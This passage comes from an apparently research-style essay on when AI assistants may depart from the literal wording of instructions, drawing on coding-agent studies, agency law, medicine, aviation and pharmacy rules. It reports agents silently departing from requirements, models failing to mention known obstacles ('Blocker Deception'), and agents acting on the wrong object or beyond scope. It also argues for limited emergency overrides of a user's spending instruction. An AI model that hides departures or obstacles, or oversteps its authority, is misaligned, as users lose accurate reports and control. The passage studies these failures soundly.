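A reliable outside signal helped more. When agents received one message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, they did as well on the next request as if the code had never been wrong. However, they had to make repairs without being told what was wrong, and the share of chains in which they broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 points.

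### Departures that agents keep to themselves

Sometimes an agent knowingly departs from the wording and doesn't mention it. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe agents that think of a way to meet a requirement but choose an approach that doesn't meet it, for a reason the agents find acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

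In one task, a program converted the fields of a data record and set aside any that failed. The agent had to write a function that would fix the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. It considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, but chose a design that could also overwrite the converted ones. In its reasoning, it wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

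The agents' reasons fell into four types, all of which could occur with the members' list.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | With the members' list |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | "Duplicates" can include entries with the same name and address |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases will not arise | Lapsed members won't have duplicates, so it skips them |
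| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | Comparing surnames and postcodes will do |
| Perceived conflict | Two requirements clash, so one can give way | Merging might lose a payment record, so a real duplicate stays |

Asking the agent directly about such choices didn't help. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether it had concluded that any requirement could be handled differently, it passed 43.4% of 113 tasks, the same as with no question. Their method, SATISFIX, changes the agent's role. Just before the agent writes code, it receives a message asking where it decided to handle a requirement differently, what it chose and why. The message is presented as coming from the people who wrote the task description and may revise it. The researchers then tell the agent that the message did not come from those people and that the task stands as written, and have it check each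 choice against the description.

The agent passed 49.6% of the tasks with both steps and 47.8% with the report alone. The full method and the direct question differed by only seven tasks in a single run, so that comparison is rather uncertain. The benefit of the full method is better established, because it averaged 50.2% over four runs, against 44.3% for the unaided agent.

Wang and Zhang's explanation is that an agent acting as a developer doesn't regard a choice it has accepted as a mistake, so it has nothing to report, whereas an agent advising on the wording has a reason to mention the same choice. Someone building an assistant could try this framing without the role-play, by having the assistant write down how the user would need to reword the request to match the plan exactly. For the members' list, the assistant would write "remove the duplicates, and treat people with the same name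 and address as one person", which the secretary needs to see.

Even with the better question, the reports were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 tasks and passed 34 of them. In the other 52 tasks it reported none and failed 30. Many of those failures may have been ordinary bugs, but an empty list of assumptions is not evidence that the work is right.

Agents also fail to report obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The summary relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) refers to "known obstacles", so the models had apparently not overlooked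 them.

Assistants often depart from an instruction when they meet an obstacle. If the file with this year's membership fees is missing and the assistant uses last year's, the invoices will look normal, and the secretary will have no reason to check them unless the assistant mentions the missing file. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. A missing file is easier to recognize as something to report than a reinterpretation the agent has already accepted, which may explain why these instructions worked when Wang and Zhang's direct question failed.

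### How much a disclosure is worth

Assumption disclosure can raise d because the reader often knows something the assistant doesn't. The secretary may have met both John Wards, and would see the mistake at once on reading that the assistant had merged them. If disclosure raises the detection probability from d₀ to d₁, the average saving is:

(1 − p)(d₁ − d₀)(H − r)

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the secretary wants such entries merged, and a disclosure would raise d from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss from a wrong departure then falls from 51 units to 11.8. Since the departure is wrong one time in ten, disclosure saves 3.92 units on average, and the burden on the reader should never exceed that. That saving is nearly four times the loss from asking a question, so a line or two is easily worth including.

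If the secretary is available, though, asking is still slightly better in this case, because it loses 1 unit, while merging with a disclosure loses 1.18 plus the time spent reading. Suppose reading the disclosure loses 0.2 units. The assistant should then merge and disclose when p is between about 0.93 and 0.995. Above that range the disclosure isn't worth reading, and below it the assistant should ask, unless p is so low that it should follow the literal wording. Without disclosure, it would have to ask for any p up to 0.98.

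An assistant that follows the literal wording can also disclose its assumptions. It could remove only the exact copies and mention that three other pairs share a name and address. The secretary can then ask it to merge those pairs, and no member's record disappears in the meantime.

### Writing the disclosure

The Model Spec says assistants should state their assumptions, but a list of everything an assistant assumed would be unreadable. By the formula, an assumption belongs in the message if it has a fair chance of being wrong, would do real damage if it were, and would otherwise probably escape notice. The assistant should therefore mention the merged members but not the order of the columns, which the secretary can see and change. Wang and Zhang's four types of reason are a useful checklist, and the assistant should also report any obstacles it met and any part of the task it didn't finish.

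The assistant should settle doubts itself when it can, rather than disclose them. If the list includes dates of birth, the assistant can see that the two John Wards were born thirty years apart and keep both.

The assistant should disclose an assumption while its effects can still be undone and before anything else depends on it. Wang and Zhang put their question just before the agent wrote code because a mistake at that point had not yet spread to later steps. The secretary should likewise hear about the merges before the renewal notices go out. If another agent will continue the work in a fresh conversation, as in the chains of requests, it won't see a remark made in the old one, so the assistant should also leave a note with the list.

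The assistant should list its assumptions in order of expected loss, largest first, rather than in the order it made them. A one in ten chance of dropping a member from a list matters more than an even chance of a badly formatted postcode. For each assumption, the assistant should give enough detail, usually names or amounts, for the reader to recognize a mistake without opening another file, and should explain how to reverse the choice.

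A poor disclosure for the members' list would be:

> I've cleaned up the members' list. I standardized the postcodes, kept the column order, assumed the phone numbers are British and used reasonable judgment to identify duplicates. Some entries may need review, so I recommend checking the list carefully.

A better one would be:

> Three of the merged entries may each combine two different people: John Ward (8 Mill Lane), Ann Lee (2 Station Road) and M. Shah (41 High Street). I assumed that entries with the same name and address were one person, even where the emails differed. If you tell me which to separate, I'll restore them. I also removed 14 exact copies, so the list now has 395 entries instead of 412.

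The first message technically discloses the important assumption, but the secretary would have to compare two lists of about 400 names to find the error. The second message names the father and son before anyone else. It is also slightly quicker to act on, because the secretary can fix the mistake with a one-word reply.

An assistant can also present its assumptions as a list that the user can edit. The rule about names and addresses would be one line, with the three merged pairs below it and a way to separate each pair. When the secretary changes a line, the assistant redoes the steps that depended on it, so it has to keep a record of those steps. For example, if the secretary separates the two Wards after the assistant has drafted renewal letters, the assistant must add one for the younger Ward.

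Editing a line also tells the assistant exactly what was wrong. In another experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, two models repaired about as many mistakes after one message naming the failing tests as after three rounds of being told only that verification had failed. A vague objection is still better than none, and a user who only suspects a mistake does little harm by mentioning it. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the repair rounds left it working.

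Long lists may work less well. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reported one or two questionable choices and then reconsidered them, it passed 67.6%, against 51.1% without SATISFIX. On tasks where it reported three or more, it passed 44.4%, against 54.2% without SATISFIX. The agent was reviewing its own choices, and a person might handle a long list differently. But Wang and Zhang suggest that a plan built on many such choices is harder to correct all at once, which would also be a problem for a person editing the list.

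### Whether readers catch the errors

In SATISFIX, the agent checks its own report, so the results don't show whether a person reading the same report would find the mistakes. The evidence on other kinds of checking is mixed. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

Suppose readers of a disclosure catch only 13.6% of the mistakes they would otherwise have missed. In the example, d then rises from 0.5 to about 0.57 instead of 0.9. At p = 0.9, the disclosure is still worth sending, because it saves 0.67 units and takes 0.2 units to read. But the assistant still needs confidence of about 0.98 to depart without asking, so a disclosure that few people read carefully doesn't justify departing more freely.

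A list can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. Suppose a secretary with no list would catch half of all mistakes, while one with a list would catch 90% of the mistakes on it and 20% of the rest. If the list includes 70% of the mistakes, the secretary catches 69% overall. If it includes only 30%, the secretary catches 41%, fewer than with no list. The 30 failed tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna reported nothing are a reason to take this possibility seriously. An assistant can reduce the danger by stating which parts of the work it didn't check.

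A developer can measure d by planting known errors in test accounts and counting how many the users catch. For real departures, two people can check the same work independently. If the second person finds 10 mistakes and the first finds 6 of those 10, the first person's detection probability is roughly 0.6. The true figure is probably lower, because both people tend to find the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones.

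People who delegate a task may fairly object that a list of assumptions hands part of the work back to them. The objection is strongest when the assistant could have checked something itself, or when the disclosure mainly protects the developer, who can point to it if a user complains. It is weaker when only the user knows the missing fact. Without dates of birth, an assistant can't tell whether there are two members named John Ward, and neither can a second model reading the same list. If the assistant doesn't mention the uncertainty, the secretary will still have to do the work in the spring, and will have to deal with an angry member as well.

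The objection also gets stronger as the assistant gets better. At p = 0.9, the secretary reads ten disclosures for every one that concerns a mistake. If disclosure raises d from 0.5 to 0.9, reading those ten loses 2 units and saves 39.2. At p = 0.999, the secretary has to read a thousand, which loses 200 units for the same saving. An assistant that is nearly always right should disclose much less, if its confidence is well founded.

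The user is worse off if the assistant treats sending a disclosure as proof that somebody has read it. Suppose the assistant assumes that d is 0.9 when it is actually 0.57. At a confidence of 0.95, it calculates an expected loss of about 0.8 units from merging the entries and disclosing the merge, compared with 1 unit from asking, so it merges and discloses. The actual expected loss from doing so is about 2.4 units.

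## How human professions handle instructions that no longer fit

People who act for others had to decide when to depart from instructions long before software existed. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have set some rules on this for agents, surgeons, pilots and others. Many of these rules depend on whether anyone could have asked first, which the three-condition proposal leaves out.

The rules are necessary because nobody can write complete instructions. Sitkoff (2013) points out that a principal, the person for whom someone else acts, can rarely foresee every circumstance or give instructions for each one. He therefore thinks that limiting the agent's discretion is not enough. His main worry is that agents will favor their own interests, whereas an assistant that merges the records of two members named John Ward has only misunderstood. But the instructions are incomplete in both cases.

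### Agents and what their principals meant

Agency law covers people who agree to act on behalf of someone else (the principal), from auctioneers to business managers. The American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers and judges, summarizes it in the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, allows an agent to do what the principal has stated or implied, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when deciding how to act.

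If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies, however odd. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the phrase as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. An assistant that knows its user calls every unfinished document a "draft" should therefore follow that usage, even if three files with "draft" in their names fit the ordinary meaning better.

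An agent may take steps that are incidental to the assigned task. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. In a similar example in Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a hotel manager may order more stationery, perhaps with small changes to the letterhead, but may not rename the hotel. By this standard, an assistant asked to delete drafts could also delete their autosaved copies if the user wanted to free up disk space, since that serves the same goal. If the user only wanted a tidier folder, deleting copies stored elsewhere would be hard to call incidental.

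Small print makes the limits of an agent's authority harder to find. In one of Open Casebook's examples, a photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit checks, and the manager understands that she may not commit the photographer to anything else. A magazine then sends a check with a line on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims. The manager may deposit the check, but under section 2.02 she has no actual authority to give up the claims. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners because the roofers' authority to buy the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale. An assistant that clicks "I accept" while buying printer ink is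 in much the same position as the roofers, unless its user has told it not to agree to any terms.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) requires agents to stay within their authority and comply with all lawful instructions, but an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. This rule supports some departures in which an assistant does less than the instruction literally says. If a user says "delete everything in the folder called old" and then saves a new file there before the assistant starts, the assistant has good reason to think the permission doesn't cover that file. The reason is weaker if the file was already there when the user gave the instruction.

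Section 2320 of the California Civil Code gives agents "power to disobey instructions" when disobeying is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Montana Code Annotated (2013) has nearly the same wording, which dates from 1895. Both statutes require a lot of confidence, because the benefit must be clear, but neither requires the act to be minor or reversible. Saylor Academy describes a similar emergency power, under which an agent who can't practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss.

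An agent's emergency power begins only when a lot is at stake, which is the opposite of the proposal's condition that an assistant may depart from the literal wording when little is at stake. The decision rule allows for both, because a large loss from following the wording (c_L) lowers the confidence needed to depart from it.

### Trusts whose makers cannot be asked

In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee to manage for others, often for decades. By the time the instructions stop fitting, the settlor may be dead. Newman (2012), in *Trust Modification or Termination for Unanticipated Circumstances*, examines how courts then change the terms under the doctrine of equitable deviation.

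Section 412 of the Massachusetts trust code allows a court to modify a trust if the settlor did not anticipate the circumstances and the change would further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the court must follow the settlor's "probable intent". Suppose a settlor in 1985 ordered her trustee to keep all the money in shares of a company that made camera film, so that her grandchildren would have a steady income. When people stopped buying film, a court could let the trustee sell the shares, because the settlor chose them only as a means of providing that income.

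A court has more power to change a trust's administrative terms, which govern how the trustee runs the trust, than to change its dispositive terms, which determine who receives the property. It can change an administrative term that has become wasteful or impracticable even if the person who created the trust foresaw the problem. A developer could similarly give an assistant more freedom to change how it sends a report than to change who receives it.

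Trustees explain their reasons to an independent person before making these changes, instead of acting on their own judgment. This is a good safeguard when the principal can't answer, but it is too slow for an emergency such as a burst pipe.

### Pilots and soldiers

A pilot often has no time for a second opinion. Under section 91.3 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules in that part of the code, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot with smoke in the cabin can leave an assigned altitude at once, but may not break a rule that has nothing to do with landing safely.

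Pilots can usually reach air traffic controllers by radio, so whether to depart from an instruction without asking depends on whether an answer would come in time. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), guidance from the US aviation regulator, requires a pilot who departs from a clearance to notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, which puts both sides back on the same plan. The regulator can also demand a written report later.

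US Army soldiers may depart from orders in a wider range of situations than pilots, who need an emergency. Under mission command, a commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result, known as the commander's intent, and leaves subordinates room to choose the method. The Army's 2012 manual describes the aim as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* says such initiative is for situations in which existing orders no longer fit or unforeseen threats or opportunities arise, so a soldier may depart from an order to gain an advantage.

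The U.S. Army's 2019 manual illustrates initiative with the American paratroopers in Sicily in 1943, who landed far from their targets, formed small groups and attacked what they found. They had little contact with their commanders, but they knew what the landing was for.

This freedom depends on preparation. The Joint Base Langley-Eustis website lists the principles of the 2019 doctrine as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. It also quotes General Townsend, who admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice fell short of it. The 2019 definition in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* allows only as much decentralization as suits the situation, so a commander can give less freedom to a unit that has not trained together.

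### Prescriptions that a pharmacist may correct

Pharmacy rules grade the changes themselves. Schedule II is the strictest US category for drugs that doctors may prescribe, and includes oxycodone and fentanyl. For these prescriptions, the Iowa Administrative Code sorts changes by what the pharmacist must do first:

- **Verify the information:** the pharmacist may add details that the patient provides, such as an address.
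- **Consult the prescriber and document it:** the pharmacist may then change the strength, dosage form, quantity, directions or date.
- **Never change:** the patient's name, the drug (except for a generic equivalent) and the prescriber's name or signature.

A pharmacist has to call the doctor about a wrong strength because it could kill someone, but a wrong address does little harm and the patient can confirm the correct one. The proposal has nothing like the final group of changes, which even a call doesn't authorize. If the doctor named the wrong drug, for example, the pharmacist needs a new prescription. Otherwise a pharmacist could change the drug, the patient or the prescriber, and the original signature would appear to approve the change.

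An assistant that handles invoices could use the same scheme. It might correct a postcode after checking it, ask before changing an amount, and require a new payment request if the payee is wrong.

States differ on how pharmacists may change a prescription. The DEA, the federal drug enforcement agency, once published a national version of this scheme, but Washington State's Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission reports that the agency has rescinded it. In its October 2022 *Changes Pharmacist May Make to Schedule II Paper Prescriptions*, the DEA told pharmacists to follow state rules while it drafted new federal ones. Iowa lets pharmacists consult the prescriber's agent, but the North Carolina Board of Pharmacy requires them to speak to the prescriber directly. North Carolina's board also lets them change the quantity only when the strength changes, and only up to the original total dose.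 If a doctor prescribes 60 tablets of 10 mg and the pharmacy has only 5 mg tablets, the pharmacist may dispense up to 120 of them after speaking to the doctor, because both come to 600 mg.

DC Health's *Changes to CII Prescriptions* requires a pharmacist who changes a prescription to speak with the prescriber, get their agreement, and note both the call and the change on the prescription. Anyone who reads it later can see that it differs from what the doctor wrote.

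### Surgeons with an unconscious patient

Surgeons sometimes find a new problem when the patient is under anesthesia and can't answer. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of a patient who had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He did it skillfully, but she sued, claiming the operation had damaged her hearing.

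The court held that a patient's consent authorizes a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". It allowed an exception when a surgeon discovers an unexpected condition during an authorized operation and leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. But this surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination, and the judges left a jury to decide whether the ear needed immediate surgery. Her family doctor had been in the room and had not objected, but that didn't settle the matter, because she had asked him there to calm her nerves and nothing showed that he could agree to a different operation for her. An assistant should be equally careful about treating a colleague's silence as the user's permission.

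Wheeler, in *The ear, the tube, and the testis*, compares this case with *Marshall v. Curry*, which a Canadian court decided in 1933. A surgeon repairing a hernia found a grossly diseased testicle and removed it. The patient was furious, but the court held that the removal was necessary to prevent serious harm or death. Both operations were permanent, neither patient had agreed to them, and both surgeons thought they were helping. The cases differed in what would probably have happened if the surgeon had waited for the patient to wake up.

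Wheeler also describes an obstetrician who found fibroids during a caesarean section and sterilized the patient because another pregnancy would be very risky. She hadn't consented, and the court agreed with her that he should have waited. The danger would come only with another pregnancy, so she had time to decide for herself. Wheeler's rule is to leave unexpected disease alone if it can safely wait for another day and another anesthetic. A second anesthetic is a far greater burden than answering a quick question, but surgeons have to accept it unless waiting would be dangerous.

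The plain proposal would have forbidden all three operations, because the mistakes would have been serious and irreversible. That is too strict for *Marshall*, where leaving the testicle in place could also have been irreversible.

### An instruction that foresaw the emergency

An emergency doesn't cancel an instruction written for that emergency. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal considered a car crash victim who arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor gave her transfusions anyway, which may have saved her life. The court upheld an award of $20,000 against him.

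Without the card, the doctor could have treated her lawfully. The court quoted a legal textbook's conditions for treating someone without consent. The patient must be unable to decide, with no authorized representative available, and waiting must appear to risk serious injury or death. It must also be true that a reasonable person would consent and that the patient probably would too. Because of the card, the doctor could not assume that she would consent.

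The doctor argued that she might have lost her faith, signed under pressure, or changed her mind on hearing the risks. The court replied that he had no evidence for any of this. With real evidence that the card did not express her wishes, he could have proceeded as in any other emergency.

The losses in the decision rule have to be the principal's, who here is the patient. If a doctor counts an unwanted transfusion as 1 unit and an avoidable death as 1,000, the rule favors transfusing whenever there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that she would have accepted blood. But the court noted that Jehovah's Witnesses believe accepting blood forfeits their chance of eternal salvation, so for her the transfusion was the larger loss. The court also treated her refusal as a right, which a doctor can't override by estimating the losses differently.

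The case also helps with the old folder. A user who says "Delete everything" may have forgotten about the file they edited today. But if they say "Delete everything, including what I edited today", they clearly remember it, and the assistant should delete the file even if that looks foolish.

### Contractors and obvious ambiguities

In US government contract law, who pays for a misreading depends on how obvious the ambiguity was. A company must ask about an obvious, or patent, ambiguity before bidding. In *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims ruled that a bidder who is on notice of such a problem and doesn't ask can't later hold the ambiguity against the government. If the ambiguity is hidden, or latent, the company may generally rely on its own reasonable reading, even if the government's reading is also reasonable, and the government bears the loss because it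 wrote the contract.

Suppose the drawings for a school show 14 windows but the price schedule lists 12. Any competent bidder would notice the conflict, so the contractor should ask which number is right. Now suppose the contract calls for painting "all exterior doors", and the school has a door between a heated corridor and an unheated porch. The contractor may never realize that anyone could call it an exterior door, and can leave it out of the price if it is reasonable to consider it an interior door.

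The test is what a reasonable contractor would have noticed, not how confident the actual contractor felt. This matters for AI assistants because they often overlook ambiguity. If a developer counted only the ambiguities an assistant had noticed, an inattentive assistant would be excused for nearly every mistake.

### The rules side by side

| Who may depart | Stakes | Reversibility | Confidence | Can the principal answer? | Reporting |
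|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disobeying an order (California) | No upper limit | Not a condition | It must clearly serve the principal | Not in time | Not in section 2320 |
| Trustee, with a court's approval | Any size | Not a condition | The court must find that the change serves the trust's purposes | Often dead | The trustee gives reasons to the court beforehand |
| Pilot | An emergency | Not a condition | The pilot judges | Not in time | To controllers as soon as possible, and in writing on request |
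| Soldier | Often life and death | Often irreversible | Rests on shared understanding of the intent | Often not | Timely two-way feedback |
| Pharmacist (Schedule II) | From a wrong address to a fatal dose | Only until the patient takes the drug | Verification or the prescriber's word | Usually, by telephone | A record of the consultation |
| Surgeon | Life or serious harm | Usually irreversible | The patient would probably consent | Not without dangerous delay | Not part of the emergency test |
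| Government contractor | Mainly money | Rework can be expensive | A reasonable reading and no obvious ambiguity | Yes, before bidding | The contractor must ask about obvious ambiguities beforehand |

Professional rules rarely state that a departure from instructions must be reversible. People invoke emergency powers when following the instruction could also do permanent damage, so banning irreversible departures would defeat their purpose. The rules instead limit the damage by requiring people to wait if they safely can and to depart no further than the emergency requires.

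### What the three conditions leave out

Suppose a user tells a home assistant, "Don't spend anything without asking me," and then boards an eight-hour flight. Two hours later, a sensor reports a leak in the apartment. The building's plumber can come at once for a nonrefundable $400 fee. If nobody stops the leak before the user lands, the damage will be about $6,000.

The plain proposal forbids calling the plumber because the $400 couldn't be recovered. Its fallbacks are to obey the instruction or to ask someone who can't answer. OpenAI's clause on scope, which allows no exceptions, also forbids the call. A human agent in California could probably call one. Even if one in five such alarms is false, spending $400 on the plumber prevents an expected loss of $4,800.

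The decision depends heavily on when the user can answer. If the user were at dinner and likely to reply within ten minutes, the extra damage might be $125, and the assistant should send a message and wait. The decision rule includes this damage in the cost of asking (k), but the plain proposal does not account for it.

Like the pilot, the assistant should depart from the instruction only as far as the emergency requires. If it can shut off the water remotely, it should do that instead of spending the $400. If it does call the plumber, the emergency justifies stopping the leak but not replacing the carpet. If the user had written, "Don't spend anything, even if there's a leak, because the landlord deals with those," the assistant should obey, as the doctor should have obeyed the card.

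Afterwards, the assistant should report that it understood the instruction and broke it. Assumption disclosure would only tell the user how it had interpreted the instruction. The report should include the instruction, the sensor reading, the time and the amount, so that the user can judge whether breaking the instruction was justified.

Professionals also answer to people other than the principal. A pilot may have to justify a deviation to the regulator, and a surgeon to a jury. A developer could likewise have someone review a sample of its assistants' emergency departures and withdraw that permission from assistants that misuse it. Such a review can prevent more bad payments like the $400 one, though it can't undo that one.

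### How far the comparison holds

In law, an AI assistant isn't an agent like the business manager or the hotel manager, because the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act. US rules on small drones, in section 107.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, give the human remote pilot the same emergency power to deviate from the rules that appears in section 91.3. The person who decides to deviate doesn't have to be on the aircraft, but a person must make that decision and must report to the regulator if asked.

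Liability is a large part of why people can trust professionals with discretion. A jury awarded $14,322.50 against the surgeon in *Mohr*, though the trial judge set the award aside as excessive and ordered a new trial. An AI assistant has no money or license to lose. Liability can still encourage care because the assistant's developer has money and a reputation at stake, but the developer isn't there when the assistant decides whether to depart from an instruction.

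Training distinguishes professionals from AI assistants less than it used to, since current models have a great deal of professional knowledge. Beyond knowledge, a license provides evidence that a particular person has exercised judgment under supervision, and a way to stop that person from practicing. A developer could test an assistant on thousands of staged emergencies, far more than any surgeon sees in training, but it is difficult to make them enough like real ones.

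Shared context is harder to replace. Open Casebook explains that an auctioneer may accept bids because auctioneers typically do so, and everyone who hires one knows it. No comparable custom covers what an AI assistant does when it finds a leak, a nearly full disk or a suspicious invoice. An assistant in a new conversation may know less about the user's purposes than a soldier knows about the commander's. An assistant with access to years of email may know more, but the user may not realize which messages it has relied on.

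After reviewing one mistake, a developer can correct every copy of an assistant, which no aviation regulator can do with pilots. But the copies also share their mistakes. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a real emergency, and the assistant mistakes another one in 10,000 for an emergency. Over ten million tasks, it will depart from its instructions in 100 real emergencies and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly ten in eleven of those departures will be unjustified.

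Attackers would also raise false alarms. A pilot can smell smoke, but an assistant may learn of an emergency only from a message, and anyone who wants it to break its instructions has a reason to claim there is no time to ask. An assistant with emergency powers should at least check for evidence the sender couldn't have faked, such as a reading from a second sensor in the apartment.

An assistant should need emergency powers less often than a surgeon does, because it can reach most users by phone and can usually keep a copy of whatever it changes. A developer could start by allowing only emergency steps that the assistant can reverse by itself, such as closing a water valve, provided the water isn't needed for something like a sprinkler system.

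In the plumber example, the user can settle the question before leaving with an instruction such as "If there's a leak and I don't answer within 20 minutes, you can spend up to $500 to stop it." The assistant then has a limit it can check and doesn't have to decide for itself when an order no longer applies.

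## Whether current models adjust to the three conditions

Few users give an assistant a limit as clear as "up to $500 if I don't answer within 20 minutes". Without one, the assistant has to judge how sure it is, how much a mistake would matter and whether anyone could undo it. Researchers can test that judgment by changing one thing about a request and seeing whether the assistant acts differently. In the tests so far, agents act differently when they lack information about which object to act on, but the amount of damage a mistake would do hardly affects their behavior.

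### One task in 32 wordings

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers routine work in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each of the benchmark's 69 task types comes from a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behavior of a real tool.

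For each task, they wrote one fully explicit instruction and then varied three things:

- **Clarity of intent (four levels):** from a fully stated action to a vague wish.
- **Certainty of target (four levels):** from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **Blast radius (two levels):** a contained system, or a shared one where a mistake spreads to other people and nobody can undo it.

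This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across a task's wordings, so any systematic difference in behavior comes from the wording. After each run, a program checked what the agent had changed. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the task intended and nothing more.

Ji and colleagues tested three models in five pairings with harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands. Depending on the pairing, the agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, by changing the wrong object, going further than the task required, or both. Including the runs in which the agent held back lowers the range to 27% to 46%.

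| What the wording varied | Agent acted | Safe success, when it acted | Wrong object, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to least clear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Intent, from clearest to least clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Blast radius, from contained to broad | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

When the target was least clear, the agents still acted in about 60% of runs, and more than 90% of those actions were wrong in some way. Vague intent did less damage, because an agent can often infer what to do with an object once the target is clear.

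A broad blast radius lowered the action rate by only 1.5 percentage points on average. That average is weighted toward the pairing with DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83% of runs at either level of blast radius. In the other four pairings, the change ranged from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 1.4.

An agent that followed the decision rule would also ignore the blast radius when the user had clearly stated both the action and the target, because it would have no need to ask what the request meant. But 30 of the 32 wordings leave something unclear, and when there is real doubt, asking is more valuable if the possible loss is larger. The agents should therefore have acted noticeably less often when the blast radius was broad.

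### Why danger alone doesn't prompt a question

Ji and colleagues attribute this pattern to whether the agent can identify something to ask about. If the target is unclear, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A broad blast radius signals danger but doesn't give the agent a specific missing fact to ask about. Very vague intent has a similar effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness but in only 49.6% at the fourth, where it was harder to say what was missing.

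The account is plausible but slightly too simple. The same pairing asked in 42.0% of runs when the potential damage was contained and 47.1% when it was broad. Ji and colleagues call this flat, but the increase may be a weak response to danger.

The account also doesn't excuse the agents. Danger seldom makes an instruction more ambiguous, but it makes asking about any existing ambiguity more important. Suppose "the old branch" could mean any of three branches. Deleting the most likely one without asking may be acceptable if a colleague has copies of all three, but not if one of them holds the only copy of next week's release.

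An agent that hesitates is more likely to ask the user a question in some harnesses than in others. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes asking an obvious option. They compared whole harnesses and did not test the tool separately, so some other difference may be responsible.

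Asking more questions didn't make the remaining actions safer. When Codex-5.1-mini acted, it crossed a boundary 67.8% of the time in Codex and about 56% in OpenCode. A tool for asking questions may still be useful, but the agent has to use it in the right cases, and DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs.

The agents also exceeded the scope most often on the tasks where mistakes spread furthest. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as an issue or a build file, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In those last two areas, an agent often has to change a shared mechanism to reach one object. For example, an agent told exactly which test alert to silence might edit a file that controls every alert, and so affect everyone else.

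### How far the results reach

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and all three models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better. Ji and colleagues also switched off the confirmations that would normally stop some commands, so the results measure the agents' own judgment, not how often such accidents happen in companies that keep confirmations on.

Blast radius had only two levels, while clarity of intent and certainty of target had four each, so any effect of blast radius was harder to detect. The broad level also combined stakes and reversibility, since mistakes there reached more people and were harder to undo. The benchmark therefore could not be used to tell whether an agent was responding to one or both.

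Changing only the prompt's wording also has a disadvantage. An agent that inspected the system would find the same files and settings whether the prompt called it contained or shared, so it might reasonably give the description less weight. The vaguer statements of intent also included hints of a live system, so some of the fall in action with those statements may have been a response to danger.

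Finally, each task has one accepted answer, so an agent that took the sensible precaution of archiving a branch instead of deleting it might fail.

### Tasks in pairs

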